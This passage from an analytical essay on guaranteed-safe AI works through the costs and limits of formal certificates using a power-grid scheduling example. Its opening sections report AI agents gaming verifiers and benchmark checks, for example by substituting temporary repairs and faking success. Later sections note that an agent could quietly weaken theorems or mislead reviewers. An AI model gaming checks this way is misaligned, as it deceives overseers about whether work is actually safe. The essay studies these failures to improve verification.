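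In the formula, this kind of selection raises L. If it made the average loss a hundred times larger, £10,000 per output, the best audit for 10,000 outputs would cost £1.1m even at the constant rate. Only the product of N and L matters, so this is also the best audit for a million outputs at the old L. But its cost would be spread over only 10,000 outputs, at £110 each instead of £18. Under the power law, the audit would cost £296 per output, which is more than the £178 that certification saves on each grid schedule. An AI could also search for schedules that mislead a human reviewer, so case-by-case review would become riskier too.

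Recent AI systems satisfy specifications that are too weak, as the vericoding results showed. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents write a specification, a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. On two sets of programming problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may not explain every failure, but the results show that a program with a valid proof can be wrong even when the agents may not be looking for loopholes.

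Other systems have exploited the checks more directly. Philipp cites a model that learned to make the verifier assume a falsehood. A script like the one in the vericoding tests can block that trick, but it can't block a trick that uses a gap in the specification itself. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark on which agents repair faults in computer systems, some agents deliberately replaced a lasting repair with a temporary one that would pass the checks. A scheduling AI could do something similar by emptying the battery to get through the certified hour, leaving no charge for the next. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In many of them, systems followed the literal wording of a task but not its intent, or broke out of limits their designers had thought secure. One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video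 game to fake success. The accounts were chosen for their interest, so they can't show how common such behaviour is, but they cover many kinds of machine learning.

Auditors can use the same kind of search. Before approving the grid model, they could have the AI schedule a simulated year and see which limits it repeatedly reaches. They would see that the line's worst-case flow is 500 MW in every hour, and would know to check that rating first. This directs their effort to the errors that matter most for that AI. A more capable AI may find errors that the old one never reached, so replacing the AI may call for a deeper audit even if the model and the grid haven't changed.

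## What must still be checked for each output

However thorough the audit, some work remains for each output, because a certificate is a conditional statement. For output number i, it has the form

M ∧ Hᵢ ⇒ Sᵢ

M means that the audited world model is right, Hᵢ means that the output-specific assumptions (certain facts about this output and its circumstances) hold, and Sᵢ means that the output meets the specification. The auditors examined the model and the specification, but they couldn't examine Hᵢ, because most of the facts behind a schedule that an AI will write in three years don't exist yet. Checking these assumptions takes an amount of work a for each output. Nuclear regulators divide the work in a similar way, since a plant built to an approved design still needs its own checks.

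If an assumption is false, the conditional remains true and a proof checker will still accept the proof. But the operator learns nothing about the line from that proof.

### What one schedule takes for granted

The grid schedule with 400 MW of gas and 50 MW from the battery passed because its worst-case flow was 490 MW, under the 500 MW limit. That result depends on the battery holding at least 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) at the start of the hour. If it holds only 30 MWh, it will be empty after 36 minutes, and the worst case will rise to 540 MW, which is over the limit.

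The battery's charge is an initial condition, and the ranges for demand and wind are parameters that change every hour. Auditors can approve the forecasting method but not tonight's forecast. An engineer can confirm that the forecast is recent and used the right weather data, but nobody can check the demand itself until the hour is over. If the ranges are wrong in one hour out of 1,000, the certificate guarantees nothing for about nine hours a year.

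Each hour also has to lie within the model's domain of validity. Suppose the engineers respond to the July accident by restricting the model to air temperatures below 25°C. A person or a program has to compare the temperature forecast with that limit before each schedule. Other limits are harder to apply. If the model assumes no unusual public event, someone has to decide whether a cup final counts as one.

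The output must also mean the same thing to the verifier as to the people who carry it out. If the AI writes "discharge the battery at 50 MW through the peak", the verifier's software might read this as the whole hour, while the control room operators stop after thirty minutes. The worst case for the second half-hour is then 540 MW again. A fixed numerical format would prevent this, and auditors could approve it once, whereas free text has to be interpreted for each output.

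Finally, the control room has to use the schedule that the verifier certified. If a dispatcher trims the gas output to 380 MW after certification, the worst case rises to 510 MW.

For code and mathematics, people must also check that the machine proved the statement they wanted. The grid operator doesn't have to check this every hour, because all its schedules must meet the same audited specification.

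### Bounds instead of exact measurements

Andrew Dickson, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a formal model of the real world is useless without detailed and complete data about initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that even a perfect model of physics could not settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

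Ammann replies that complete data would be critical only for a model that predicts exact values. A model that works with ranges requires only that the true value lie inside the range. This is convincing for the battery. If its meter can be wrong by up to 5 MWh either way, a reading of 55 MWh proves that the battery holds the required 50 MWh. The operator has to install and calibrate the meter, which costs little per schedule, and accept some unnecessary refusals. For example, a reading of 52 MWh isn't good enough, even though the battery may well hold 50.

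The reply is less helpful where nobody knows a safe range. Biologists would have to learn a great deal about human cells before they could bound what a new virus can do to any of them. The bound would then apply to every virus, so this work counts toward A, the effort of the first audit, and not toward a.

Shorter time horizons also make initial conditions easier to handle, because the operator can replace old predictions with fresh measurements. Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after the advanced controller's next few steps. However, a person or machine has to recheck the starting conditions for every certificate. If the grid operator certified five-minute schedules instead of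 hourly ones, it would need 105,120 certificates a year. At the illustrative £20 each, checking their assumptions would cost £2.1m a year, more than the whole audit, so short horizons are affordable only if machines do nearly all of this checking.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Its wiring might differ from the design, or it might contain a back door or a manufacturing defect. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has changed the system since. She accepts that people also need reasons to trust the hardware.

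For a schedule, the verifier could compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single digit, and sign it with a secret key. The control-room software would recompute the hash and reject any schedule that didn't match. This costs far less than a penny per schedule, and it would have stopped the dispatcher from trimming the gas output. But the signature shows only that the file is unchanged, so it will still be valid if a faulty valve holds the gas station at 380 MW.

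People have to inspect the equipment to find a fault like that, and the cost per output depends on how much each machine is used. If a yearly inspection of the power station and battery costs £20,000 (again illustrative), it adds about £2.30 to each hourly schedule. For a laboratory machine that handles 100 orders a year, the same inspection adds £200 to each order. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They suggest hardware that erases its private keys when someone tampers with it, so that it can no longer sign anything. This could reduce the number of inspections, although buyers would still have to trust the manufacturer.

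Dickson is right that a claim about a machine is harder to check than a mathematical proof, but the extra work is modest for equipment that makes thousands of decisions a year.

### One specification for every DNA order

Some companies make DNA to order, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose screening each sequence before synthesis. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the specification would require the risk of harmful use to stay below a cautious bound. The same specification applies to every order. A DNA sequence is already a string of letters that the model can use, so nobody has to interpret it.

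The main output-specific question is what the customer will do with the DNA. Ammann proposes that the analysis cover all sequences that someone could make from an order by "bench-top manipulation". This is a good way to limit output-specific assumptions, because a model that considered only the sequence as ordered would need an assumption about each customer's plans.

Building the model is the hard part. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal asks for "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann's cruder test, which compares viral and human proteins, requires much less knowledge.

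### A new statement for every proof

Verified code and mathematics divide the checking effort in the opposite way. All Lean users rely on the same small proof checker, so trust in it is easy to share. But each proof has its own statement, which someone has to read to find out what the proof establishes.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems get the statement wrong by having several of them translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. One system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could read Lean's error messages and try again. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the textbook. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and a majority found that 54 were wrong, which is more than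 a quarter of all the translations that compiled.

One textbook statement says that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. Lean's mathematical library gives matrices that have no inverse an "inverse" of zero. In the translation, a set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions, although it doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, so even experts who read carefully can miss such an error.

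Feedback from Lean caused part of the problem. Across the versions of the agent that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected the translations that made up 22 of those points. An agent trying to make a translation compile may change what the statement means.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 translations that compiled, by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by two AI systems found only four real errors among them. Those errors make up 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus was one of the two reviewers.

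### False alarms and hidden corrections

Fewer errors don't reduce the reading in proportion. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that a judge wrongly rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it wrongly accepts. Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

With f and m both at 10%, this share is 79% if three in ten translations are wrong, but 8% if one in a hundred is. At the lower error rate, people would have to read about 11 of every 100 translations to catch 0.9 errors on average, and one unfaithful translation in every 1,000 outputs would get through. Developers need better judges as well as better translators to reduce a.

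Errors may also be most common where they do the most harm. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts found 18 unfaithful translations among 1,038 correct steps, but 22 among 117 incorrect ones. One likely cause was that Lean rejected mistaken steps, so the software corrected them and then checked the corrected versions. A translator that did the same with an unsafe output would hide the danger from the verifier.

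Programs have similar problems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification weak if it allows more than one result for the same input. The paper's tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second program that satisfies it but gives a different result. One specification was for a program that counts the rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. It required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 passed. For a ladder whose only rung was at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the right answer was 462.

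Of the 3,910 specifications examined, 85% were weak. In one part of the collection, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark were actually weak. These are benchmark exercises, and a weak specification isn't always a mistake. For example, a safety specification for the grid should allow many different schedules. A strong specification can also be wrong, because the single result it requires may be one that nobody wants.

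Some verified programs have almost no specification. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing pipeline in which the verifier accepted 99.1% of programs for a set of simple coding tasks. Of those accepted, 94.7% contained no formal claim about the program's result. The verifier had established only more basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops, because the pipeline required nothing more. They blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure.

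### Asking the user

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is about translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. If someone asks a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, depending on whether one copy of the 2 should stay. An AI could write a program for either reading and prove it correct. Lahiri argues that only the user can say which specification is right, so an auditor cannot choose one in advance for everyone.

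However, the user may not have to read any formal logic. A system called TiCoder writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed result is correct. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that a few well-chosen questions can replace a lot of reading.

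Tests can also expose faulty specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the tests supplied with a set of Dafny programs revealed every defective specification. That result depends on good tests, and if someone has to write new ones for each output, that work is part of *a*.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks for chatbots have the same problem. The same rules can check many answers, but software must first translate each answer into logic. Suppose an airline gives refunds for 24 hours after booking, and its chatbot tells a customer, "You can cancel by tomorrow and get your money back." Whether this is right depends on when the customer booked and on whether "by tomorrow" includes tomorrow evening. The logical check is reliable only for the reading used in the translation. Amazon's access policies avoid this problem because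 customers already write them in a formal language.

### Making the checks cheaper

The simplest way to reduce a is to have a program check the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to carry runtime monitors that check whether the model's assumptions about road conditions still hold, and that start a backup action if they don't. For the grid, a program could read the battery meter, the age of the forecast and the expected temperature, and send any doubtful schedule to an engineer. If r is the share of schedules that it sends, the running cost per schedule becomes

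v + a + r·c

Suppose automation cuts a from £20 to £2, and 5% of hours are too hot for the model. The average cost then falls from £22 to £2 + £2 + £10 = £14. If the program refused more than 9% of schedules, the engineers' reviews would cost more than the automation saved.

Another way is to prove a result for all values of a parameter at once. With 400 MW of gas and 50 MW from the battery, the flow is at most the highest demand minus the lowest wind minus 450 MW. One proof therefore covers every hour in which the gap between highest demand and lowest wind is at most 950 MW, and the hourly check is a single subtraction. This condition is exact, so every schedule that is safe within the model passes. On a real network the exact condition could be very complicated, so engineers would probably use a simpler, stricter one and reject some schedules that could have passed with their own proof.

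A more conservative model can remove an assumption. If the engineers used the hot-weather rating of 450 MW all year, nobody would have to check the temperature, but the lowest gas output that could pass would rise from 390 to 440 MW. At the earlier illustrative premium of £10 per megawatt-hour, the extra gas would cost £500 an hour, far more than checking the temperature, and it would be unnecessary in cool weather.

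Refusing DNA sequences unnecessarily could mean losing medicines. Ammann proposes to recover some of the rejected sequences by developing antibodies that neutralise the threat each one poses, and to refuse only those for which no antibody can work. Each antibody would go into a database for later use. Screening would then reject fewer useful sequences, but each new kind of threat would require laboratory work, which costs much more than a computer check.

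### When the saving disappears

At the grid's illustrative prices, certification saves £198 − a per schedule, so the £2m audit pays for itself after 2,000,000/(198 − a) schedules. The table shows how this break-even number changes with a, assuming an engineer does all the checking at £100 an hour. It excludes the cost of re-audits.

| Cost of checking assumptions, a | Engineer's time | Saving per schedule | Time to break even |
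|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 12 minutes | £178 | 1.3 years |
| £100 | 1 hour | £98 | 2.3 years |
| £150 | 1 hour 30 minutes | £48 | 4.8 years |
| £190 | 1 hour 54 minutes | £8 | 29 years |
| £198 | 1 hour 59 minutes | £0 | Never |

The audit becomes a poor investment well before *a* reaches £198. If the operator expects to replace the model after five years, the audit is worthwhile only if *a* stays below about £152. If an engineer needs an hour and a half to confirm the forecast, the equipment and the meaning of the schedule, that time uses up nearly all of the certificate's benefit.

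For verified code, a is the human effort needed to confirm that the specification is right, and c is the effort needed to review the program. A proof saves little effort if the specification is nearly as long and difficult as the program.

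## Which certificates survive a change to the model

The break-even figures assume that the operator keeps the same audited model for years, but engineers will need to edit it. They may find an error, such as the line rating that caused the July accident. The region may buy equipment that the model doesn't describe, or better weather science may justify a narrower range for wind. The operator may want the model to cover voltage too, and people may change their minds about how much risk is acceptable. In its 2024 call for work on the theory of Safeguarded AI, ARIA wants the people affected to keep adjusting the specification as their needs change.

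An hourly schedule is out of date within the hour, so after an edit to the model the operator certifies the next schedule against the new version. Other certificates have to last longer. The operator keeps a cautious fallback schedule ready, and may rely for years on the general proof that covers every hour with a small enough gap between demand and wind. A verified program may also stay in use for years. If each edit cancelled all these certificates, a shared audit would save much less.

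### Removing and adding behaviours

A certificate usually claims that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification. If a revised model allows only behaviours that the old one allowed, the claim still holds. Suppose better forecasts let the engineers raise the model's minimum wind output from 120 to 150 MW. The schedule with 400 MW of gas had a certified worst-case flow of 490 MW. The 490 MW figure is still a correct upper bound, although a new calculation would give 460 MW.

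Refusals don't carry over. The verifier refused a schedule with 380 MW of gas because its worst case was 510 MW, but with the new floor the worst case is 480 MW and the schedule passes. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) describes this asymmetry for abstractions, which are simplified models that lump many real states together. Like any sound over-approximation, an abstraction can prove the real system safe, but a bad run in the abstraction doesn't prove the real system unsafe, because the real system may be unable to produce that run.

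Anyone can see whether one range lies inside another. For larger models, a machine can make the comparison step by step. *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives a standard definition for this. The old model "simulates" the new one if each starting state of the new model has a partner among the old model's starting states, partners agree on the facts that matter, and whenever the new model takes a step, the old model can step from the partner state to a partner of the new state. Any property that holds on all runs of the old model then holds on all runs of the new one.

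When an edit adds behaviours, the operator has to recheck every certificate that relied on the changed part. The correction after July added hot afternoons on which the line overheats above 450 MW. The schedule with a worst case of 490 MW fails on such a day, while a fallback schedule with 450 MW of gas and a worst case of 440 MW passes. The operator can determine both results without a new proof if the certificates record the worst-case figure and not just "passed".

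After a change, sometimes only the additions need checking. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) gives algorithms for rechecking an agent's plan after the agent adapts it. If the adapted plan allows more actions at some point, one algorithm first looks up whether the earlier verification reached that point. If it did, the algorithm checks only the added actions, because the old ones are already known to comply.

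An edit that looks like a restriction can still add behaviours. When the engineers stop the modelled gas power station from jumping to 400 MW, they also add the twenty-minute climb, during which the line may carry up to 590 MW.

Weakening the specification preserves certificates, because an output that met the stricter specification also meets the looser one. Strengthening the specification does not preserve them. The table applies these rules to the schedule with a worst case of 490 MW.

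| Edit | Example | The schedule's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove behaviours | Wind floor rises from 120 to 150 MW | Survives |
| Add behaviours | Wind floor falls from 120 to 60 MW | Needs a recheck, and fails at 550 MW |
| Weaken the specification | Limit rises from 500 to 520 MW | Survives |
| Strengthen the specification | Limit falls from 500 to 480 MW | Needs a recheck, and fails |

### Claims that an option remains available

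Some safety claims are about what the operators can do, and these may fail when an edit removes behaviours. Suppose demand reaches 1,110 MW, 50 MW above the forecast range. With little wind, the line would carry 540 MW. The operators could reduce this to 490 MW by raising the battery's output from 50 to 100 MW, so their safety case includes the claim that they can always do this.

Now the manufacturer restricts the battery to 60 MW, and the engineers remove the higher outputs from the model. The schedule's certificate survives, since the schedule needs only 50 MW from the battery. The emergency claim fails, because the battery can now reduce the flow only to 530 MW.

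Piribauer and Zschuppe give an abstract example, a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step. In a coarse abstraction that lumps several values together, the counter can reach 0 in three steps, but that path no longer exists in a finer abstraction of the same counter.

Some models avoid the problem by keeping two descriptions, one of the steps that may happen and one of the steps that are definitely possible. In such a model, a certificate survives an edit if the edit adds no steps that may happen and removes none that are definitely possible. This matters for the trustworthy backups that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for, because certifying a backup means certifying that a safe option exists.

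### Small changes in probability

Suppose the operator plans a whole day at once, and a certificate certifies that the chance of the line exceeding its limit during those 24 hours is at most 0.001. The engineers then revise the chance that the gas station fails in any given hour from 0.00002 to 0.00003. The new model allows the same events as the old one, but the station is now more likely to fail.

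Total variation distance measures the size of such an edit. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event, and here it is 0.00001 per hour. If the models differ by at most δ at each step, whatever state the system is in, then over n steps

P_new(violation) ≤ P_old(violation) + nδ

For the grid, the new bound is 0.001 + 24 × 0.00001 = 0.00124. If the operator accepts a risk of 0.002 a day, the certificate is still good enough, and nobody has to search for a new proof.

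The proof uses coupling, which means running both models side by side from the same state and drawing their random outcomes jointly so that they agree as often as possible. Two distributions at distance δ overlap in all but δ of their probability, so the two draws can agree with probability 1 − δ. While the draws keep agreeing, both runs have the same history, so one run can break the limit without the other only if their draws have differed at some step. The chance of this is at most δ per step, and therefore at most nδ over n steps.

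Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a slightly tighter limit on the increase, 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, and show that no smaller limit holds in general. This limit applies to any property that can be decided within a fixed number of steps, and it extends to systems in which a controller chooses actions, provided that the comparison covers every policy the controller might use. Reinforcement learning researchers use a related result, the simulation lemma, to bound errors in predicted reward. Lobel and Parr (2024) give its tightest form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

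Four edits of this size bring the grid's bound to 0.00196. A fifth would take it past the 0.002 limit, so the verifier would have to recalculate the risk. An edit can add more risk over a longer horizon, and a single edit with δ = 0.00001 could add 8.4 percentage points over a year of hourly steps. With no limit on the number of steps, even a tiny δ may give no useful bound. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) explains that one of two nearly identical systems may be able to reach a state that the other can never reach.

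Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 940 and 1,060 MW, and the engineers move the whole range up by 1 MW. The total variation distance is 1/120, which adds 20 percentage points to the bound over 24 hours. But the flow rises by only 1 MW, which a schedule with 10 MW to spare can absorb. The bound is therefore best suited to edits that change the probability of rare events. ARIA's call suggests that the modelling language could also handle Kantorovich distances, which account for how far the probability has to move.

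### Recording what each proof used

At £2 a certificate, the grid operator could afford to recheck every certificate after each edit to the model. Where proofs are long, a machine can save work if each certificate lists the parts of the model that its proof used. The proof of 490 MW uses the highest demand and the lowest wind, but not the highest wind. If a new turbine extends the wind range from 120–260 MW to 120–320 MW, the model allows new evenings, but the certificate remains valid. On a network with thousands of lines, a machine can find the constraints a proof used from the weights in the proof, because a constraint with a weight of zero was not used.

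*Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes a versioning design in which each certificate lists its premises, the procedure that verified it and the tools it depends on. After an update, a version record shows which results still apply and which need rechecking.

Human judgements need similar records. Rewriting a definition in Lean can change the meaning of a theorem that uses it without changing the theorem's text. A line-by-line comparison then shows no change to the theorem, and the automatic tests that run after each change recheck the proof but not the reviewer's judgement. *ProofPatch* (2026) presents a tool that stores each review with fingerprints of the theorem's statement and of every definition it depends on, so that software can tell which reviews a change has affected. Auditors of the grid model could do the same. After replacing a battery, they would then reopen only the conclusions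 that depended on the old one.

### Contracts between parts

Dependency records save little work if every proof depends on the whole model. Engineers can avoid this by building the model from parts that affect one another only in stated ways. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract (A, G): the part guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy A. The battery's contract might be that it delivers 50 MW for an hour, provided that it starts with at least 50 MWh. The proof about the line uses only the guarantee. If the operator installs a battery of a different design, someone has to check that it meets the contract, but the proof about the line remains valid.

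Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove that if each part of a system satisfies its contract and the connections between the parts are certified, the whole system is certified too. Certifying the connections requires proving that each part receives what it assumes, either from the other parts' guarantees or from the assumption about the outside world, and that the parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee for the whole. This general rule also applies to certificates based on Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles. The work, funded by ARIA, is pure mathematics, and Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for later.

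Other researchers have made contracts easier to compute with. The standard definition uses sets of behaviours, which a program can't handle directly, so *Pacti* (2023) represents contracts as lists of constraints. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) covers an operation called the quotient, which finds the least demanding contract for a missing part that still lets the whole system keep its guarantee. With 400 MW of gas, the grid's battery needs to guarantee only 40 MW, because 1,060 − 120 − 400 − 40 = 500. If the battery aged and could deliver only 45 MW, it would break its 50 MW contract, but the line would stay within its limit.

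Contracts limit how far a change spreads only if they cover every way the parts affect one another. A heatwave lowers the line's rating, and it may also raise demand for cooling and reduce the gas station's output. If none of the contracts covers temperature, they may all be accurate on ordinary days but fail at the same time during a heatwave.

### Rechecking only what changed

When a certificate does need rechecking, the verifier may be able to reuse most of the earlier work. In an example from *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026), a programmer corrects one faulty condition in a sorting program, and the verifier re-evaluates only the part of the program's structure around that condition. *Janus* (2025) applies the idea to the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. After a change to one record, the tool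 recomputes the rules for one server and can reuse stored results. In the paper's example, changing that one record reverses the result for one of the properties being checked.

*Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* proposes that, after an update, software suppliers send only the difference between the old certificate and the new one. The customer then checks less, but has to store the old certificate and a table of dependencies.

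Engineers can also prepare for edits they expect. *A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (2013) describes a method that leaves changeable probabilities as symbols, so the verifier produces a formula instead of a number. If the gas station's failure rate had been a symbol, the engineers could have put 0.00003 into the formula and calculated the exact new risk without the nδ bound.

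Mathematicians already maintain proofs on a large scale. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for the proof assistant Isabelle, has 4.8 million lines. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on maintaining Lean's main mathematical library, mentions tools that automatically test how a change affects dependent projects. It adds that researchers have written relatively little about how to maintain such libraries.

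### What ARIA plans to build

ARIA wants comparable tools for models of physical systems. In its 2024 call, it asked for a modelling language with version control, in which a small change to one component would require only a small change to the certificates. In February 2025, ARIA offered £14.2m for the software and its user interfaces. The requirements included distributed version control for world models and specifications, and proof checking in several formats.

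In her 2026 thesis, Ammann describes the planned system in more detail. It would store models as structured objects instead of text files, so that when two people's edits conflict, it could identify the constraint they violate. It could reject changes that lack a proof, and it wouldn't have to recheck the whole database whenever someone adds a fact. It would store certificates next to the models they apply to, and AI agents could work on many versions at once.

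Ammann calls these features "high-level desiderata", and much of the system still exists only as a specification. By August 2026, seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, but ARIA still described the single definition of the modelling languages as an intended output. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Some components already exist, and Ammann's reading list includes CatColab, a shared environment for building formal models, and Automerge, which merges edits people make separately.

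### What a recheck cannot establish

Suppose this system existed, and an engineer mistakenly raised the model's minimum wind output from 120 to 180 MW. The edit only removes behaviours, so every old certificate survives. But the verifier would start to certify schedules with as little as 330 MW of gas. With that much gas, on an evening with high demand and 120 MW of wind, the line would carry 560 MW. In the extreme case, a model that contradicts itself allows no behaviour at all, so every schedule passes.

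Removing behaviours from the model or weakening the specification preserves the certificates but may hide a real danger, so these edits need the most careful audit even though they need the least rechecking. Adding behaviours or strengthening the specification leads to rechecks and refusals, but it can't make a sound over-approximation unsound.

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) warns of a similar danger when AI repairs proofs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped repair a proof about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. The old proof assumed something that became false once programs could overwrite stored data. During such a repair, an agent could quietly weaken the theorem or add a precondition, and the proof checker would still accept the result. Here the final theorem stayed the same, so reviewers could compare it with the original. That comparison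 isn't enough for a world model, because the meaning of "the line stays within its limit" depends on what the model currently allows.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes letting AI write the revisions. It is a research agenda, not a working system. If a delivery robot found a warehouse corridor blocked, a language model would rewrite the specification and the world model, and a verifier would check one against the other. The robot would then act on the result and collect new observations, which might expose some errors. But if the language model had made both the specification and the world model too permissive, the verifier would find nothing wrong.

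AI could also produce revisions faster than people can audit them. Ammann already sees AI-generated work outpacing the auditing workflows that organisations designed for human authors. If an AI proposed ten revisions to the grid model each week and the auditors could examine two, 416 would be waiting after a year. The operator would have to choose between keeping a model with known faults and adopting unaudited revisions.

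Under the survival rules, the operator could shorten the queue by adopting edits that make the model more cautious at once and holding the rest for the auditors. A machine can often tell which kind an edit is. If the AI reported that the line overheats at 450 MW on hot days, the operator could use the lower rating that afternoon. If the report was wrong, the region would have burned some unnecessary gas or used its fallback schedule. But operators have more to gain from edits that relax the model, so most proposed revisions would probably still have to wait for the auditors. At the earlier illustrative prices, for example, raising the floor for wind by 60 MW saves £600 an hour.

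## When the world changes and the model does not

Suppose nobody edits the grid model for three years. Meanwhile, the joints on the line corrode, and the load at which the line overheats falls from 500 to 480 MW. The schedule with 400 MW of gas still has a certified worst case of 490 MW. The proof that the flow stays under 500 MW still checks, and its conclusion is still true, but a flow of 490 MW would now overheat the line. The signature is still valid, and the dependency records list nothing to recheck because no file has changed.

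Domain drift is a change in the world that makes an unchanged model less accurate or moves its use outside its domain of validity. The rules about which certificates remain valid after an edit can't help until someone notices the change and edits the model.

### How an unchanged model goes wrong

Corrosion changes a parameter. An engineer can repair the model by testing the line again and replacing one number.

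A model is harder to repair when a new mechanism appears, because nothing in the model represents it. Suppose 10,000 households install car chargers that draw 7 kilowatts each and start when the price of electricity drops. Demand can then jump by 70 MW within a minute, and the 490 MW schedule has only 10 MW to spare. Forecasters could previously rely on household choices averaging out because they were more or less independent, but these chargers all respond to the same price signal and start together.

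The AI's own outputs can also cause drift. The scheduling AI imports as much power as the model allows, so the line runs hotter than it did under human dispatchers and may age faster. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a million safe miles may show that a self-driving car is reliable, but that result no longer applies if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. They want developers to assume there will be "distributional shift", a change in the mix of situations a system meets, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

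### Ariane 5

A model can also remain accurate for the conditions it describes while people start using it under different ones. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in such a conversion. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They judged that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

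Their reasoning held for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The unit shut down and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that didn't exist, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load. A backup unit with identical software had failed for the same reason less than a tenth of a second before the first unit.

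The inquiry board found that the inertial reference unit's specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and that nobody had tested the unit against it. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had relied on an informal argument that the unit was safe, not a formal proof, but the argument was as conditional as a certificate. If they had recorded the largest horizontal velocity for which it held, comparing that limit with the new trajectory would have exposed the problem before launch.

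### A small chance of error every hour

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong, and argue that a guarantee can take this into account. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each one. A policy that is provably safe in the model is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The policy is guaranteed to be safe if the model is right at every step. At each step, if the model has been right at all earlier steps, the chance that it is right at this one is at least 1 − ε. Multiplying these chances gives the bound.

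For the grid, each step is an hour. Even with an ε of 0.0001, or one wrong hour in 10,000, the guarantee falls to 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 0.42, over the 8,760 hours of a year.

| Time | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |
| 30 days | 93.1% | 99.3% | 99.93% |
| 1 year | 41.6% | 91.6% | 99.1% |
| 5 years | 1.3% | 64.5% | 95.7% |

The 0.42 is a minimum. The line's chance of overheating may be lower than 58%, because the model can be wrong for an hour without causing harm. For example, if the line's limit has fallen to 480 MW but the flow is 370 MW, the line doesn't overheat. Still, the proof guarantees only 0.42, so any claim of a higher figure needs other evidence.

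Errors can be dependent, as long as ε limits the chance of an error in each hour given that the model was right in all earlier hours. If ε only limits the overall chance of an error in each hour, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, or about 0.12 for the year. Drift also tends to persist. An average of 0.876 wrong hours a year could come from isolated errors spread over many years, or from one entirely wrong year in 10,000. An error-free year is far more likely in the second case, but when the model fails, every schedule for a year relies on a wrong model.

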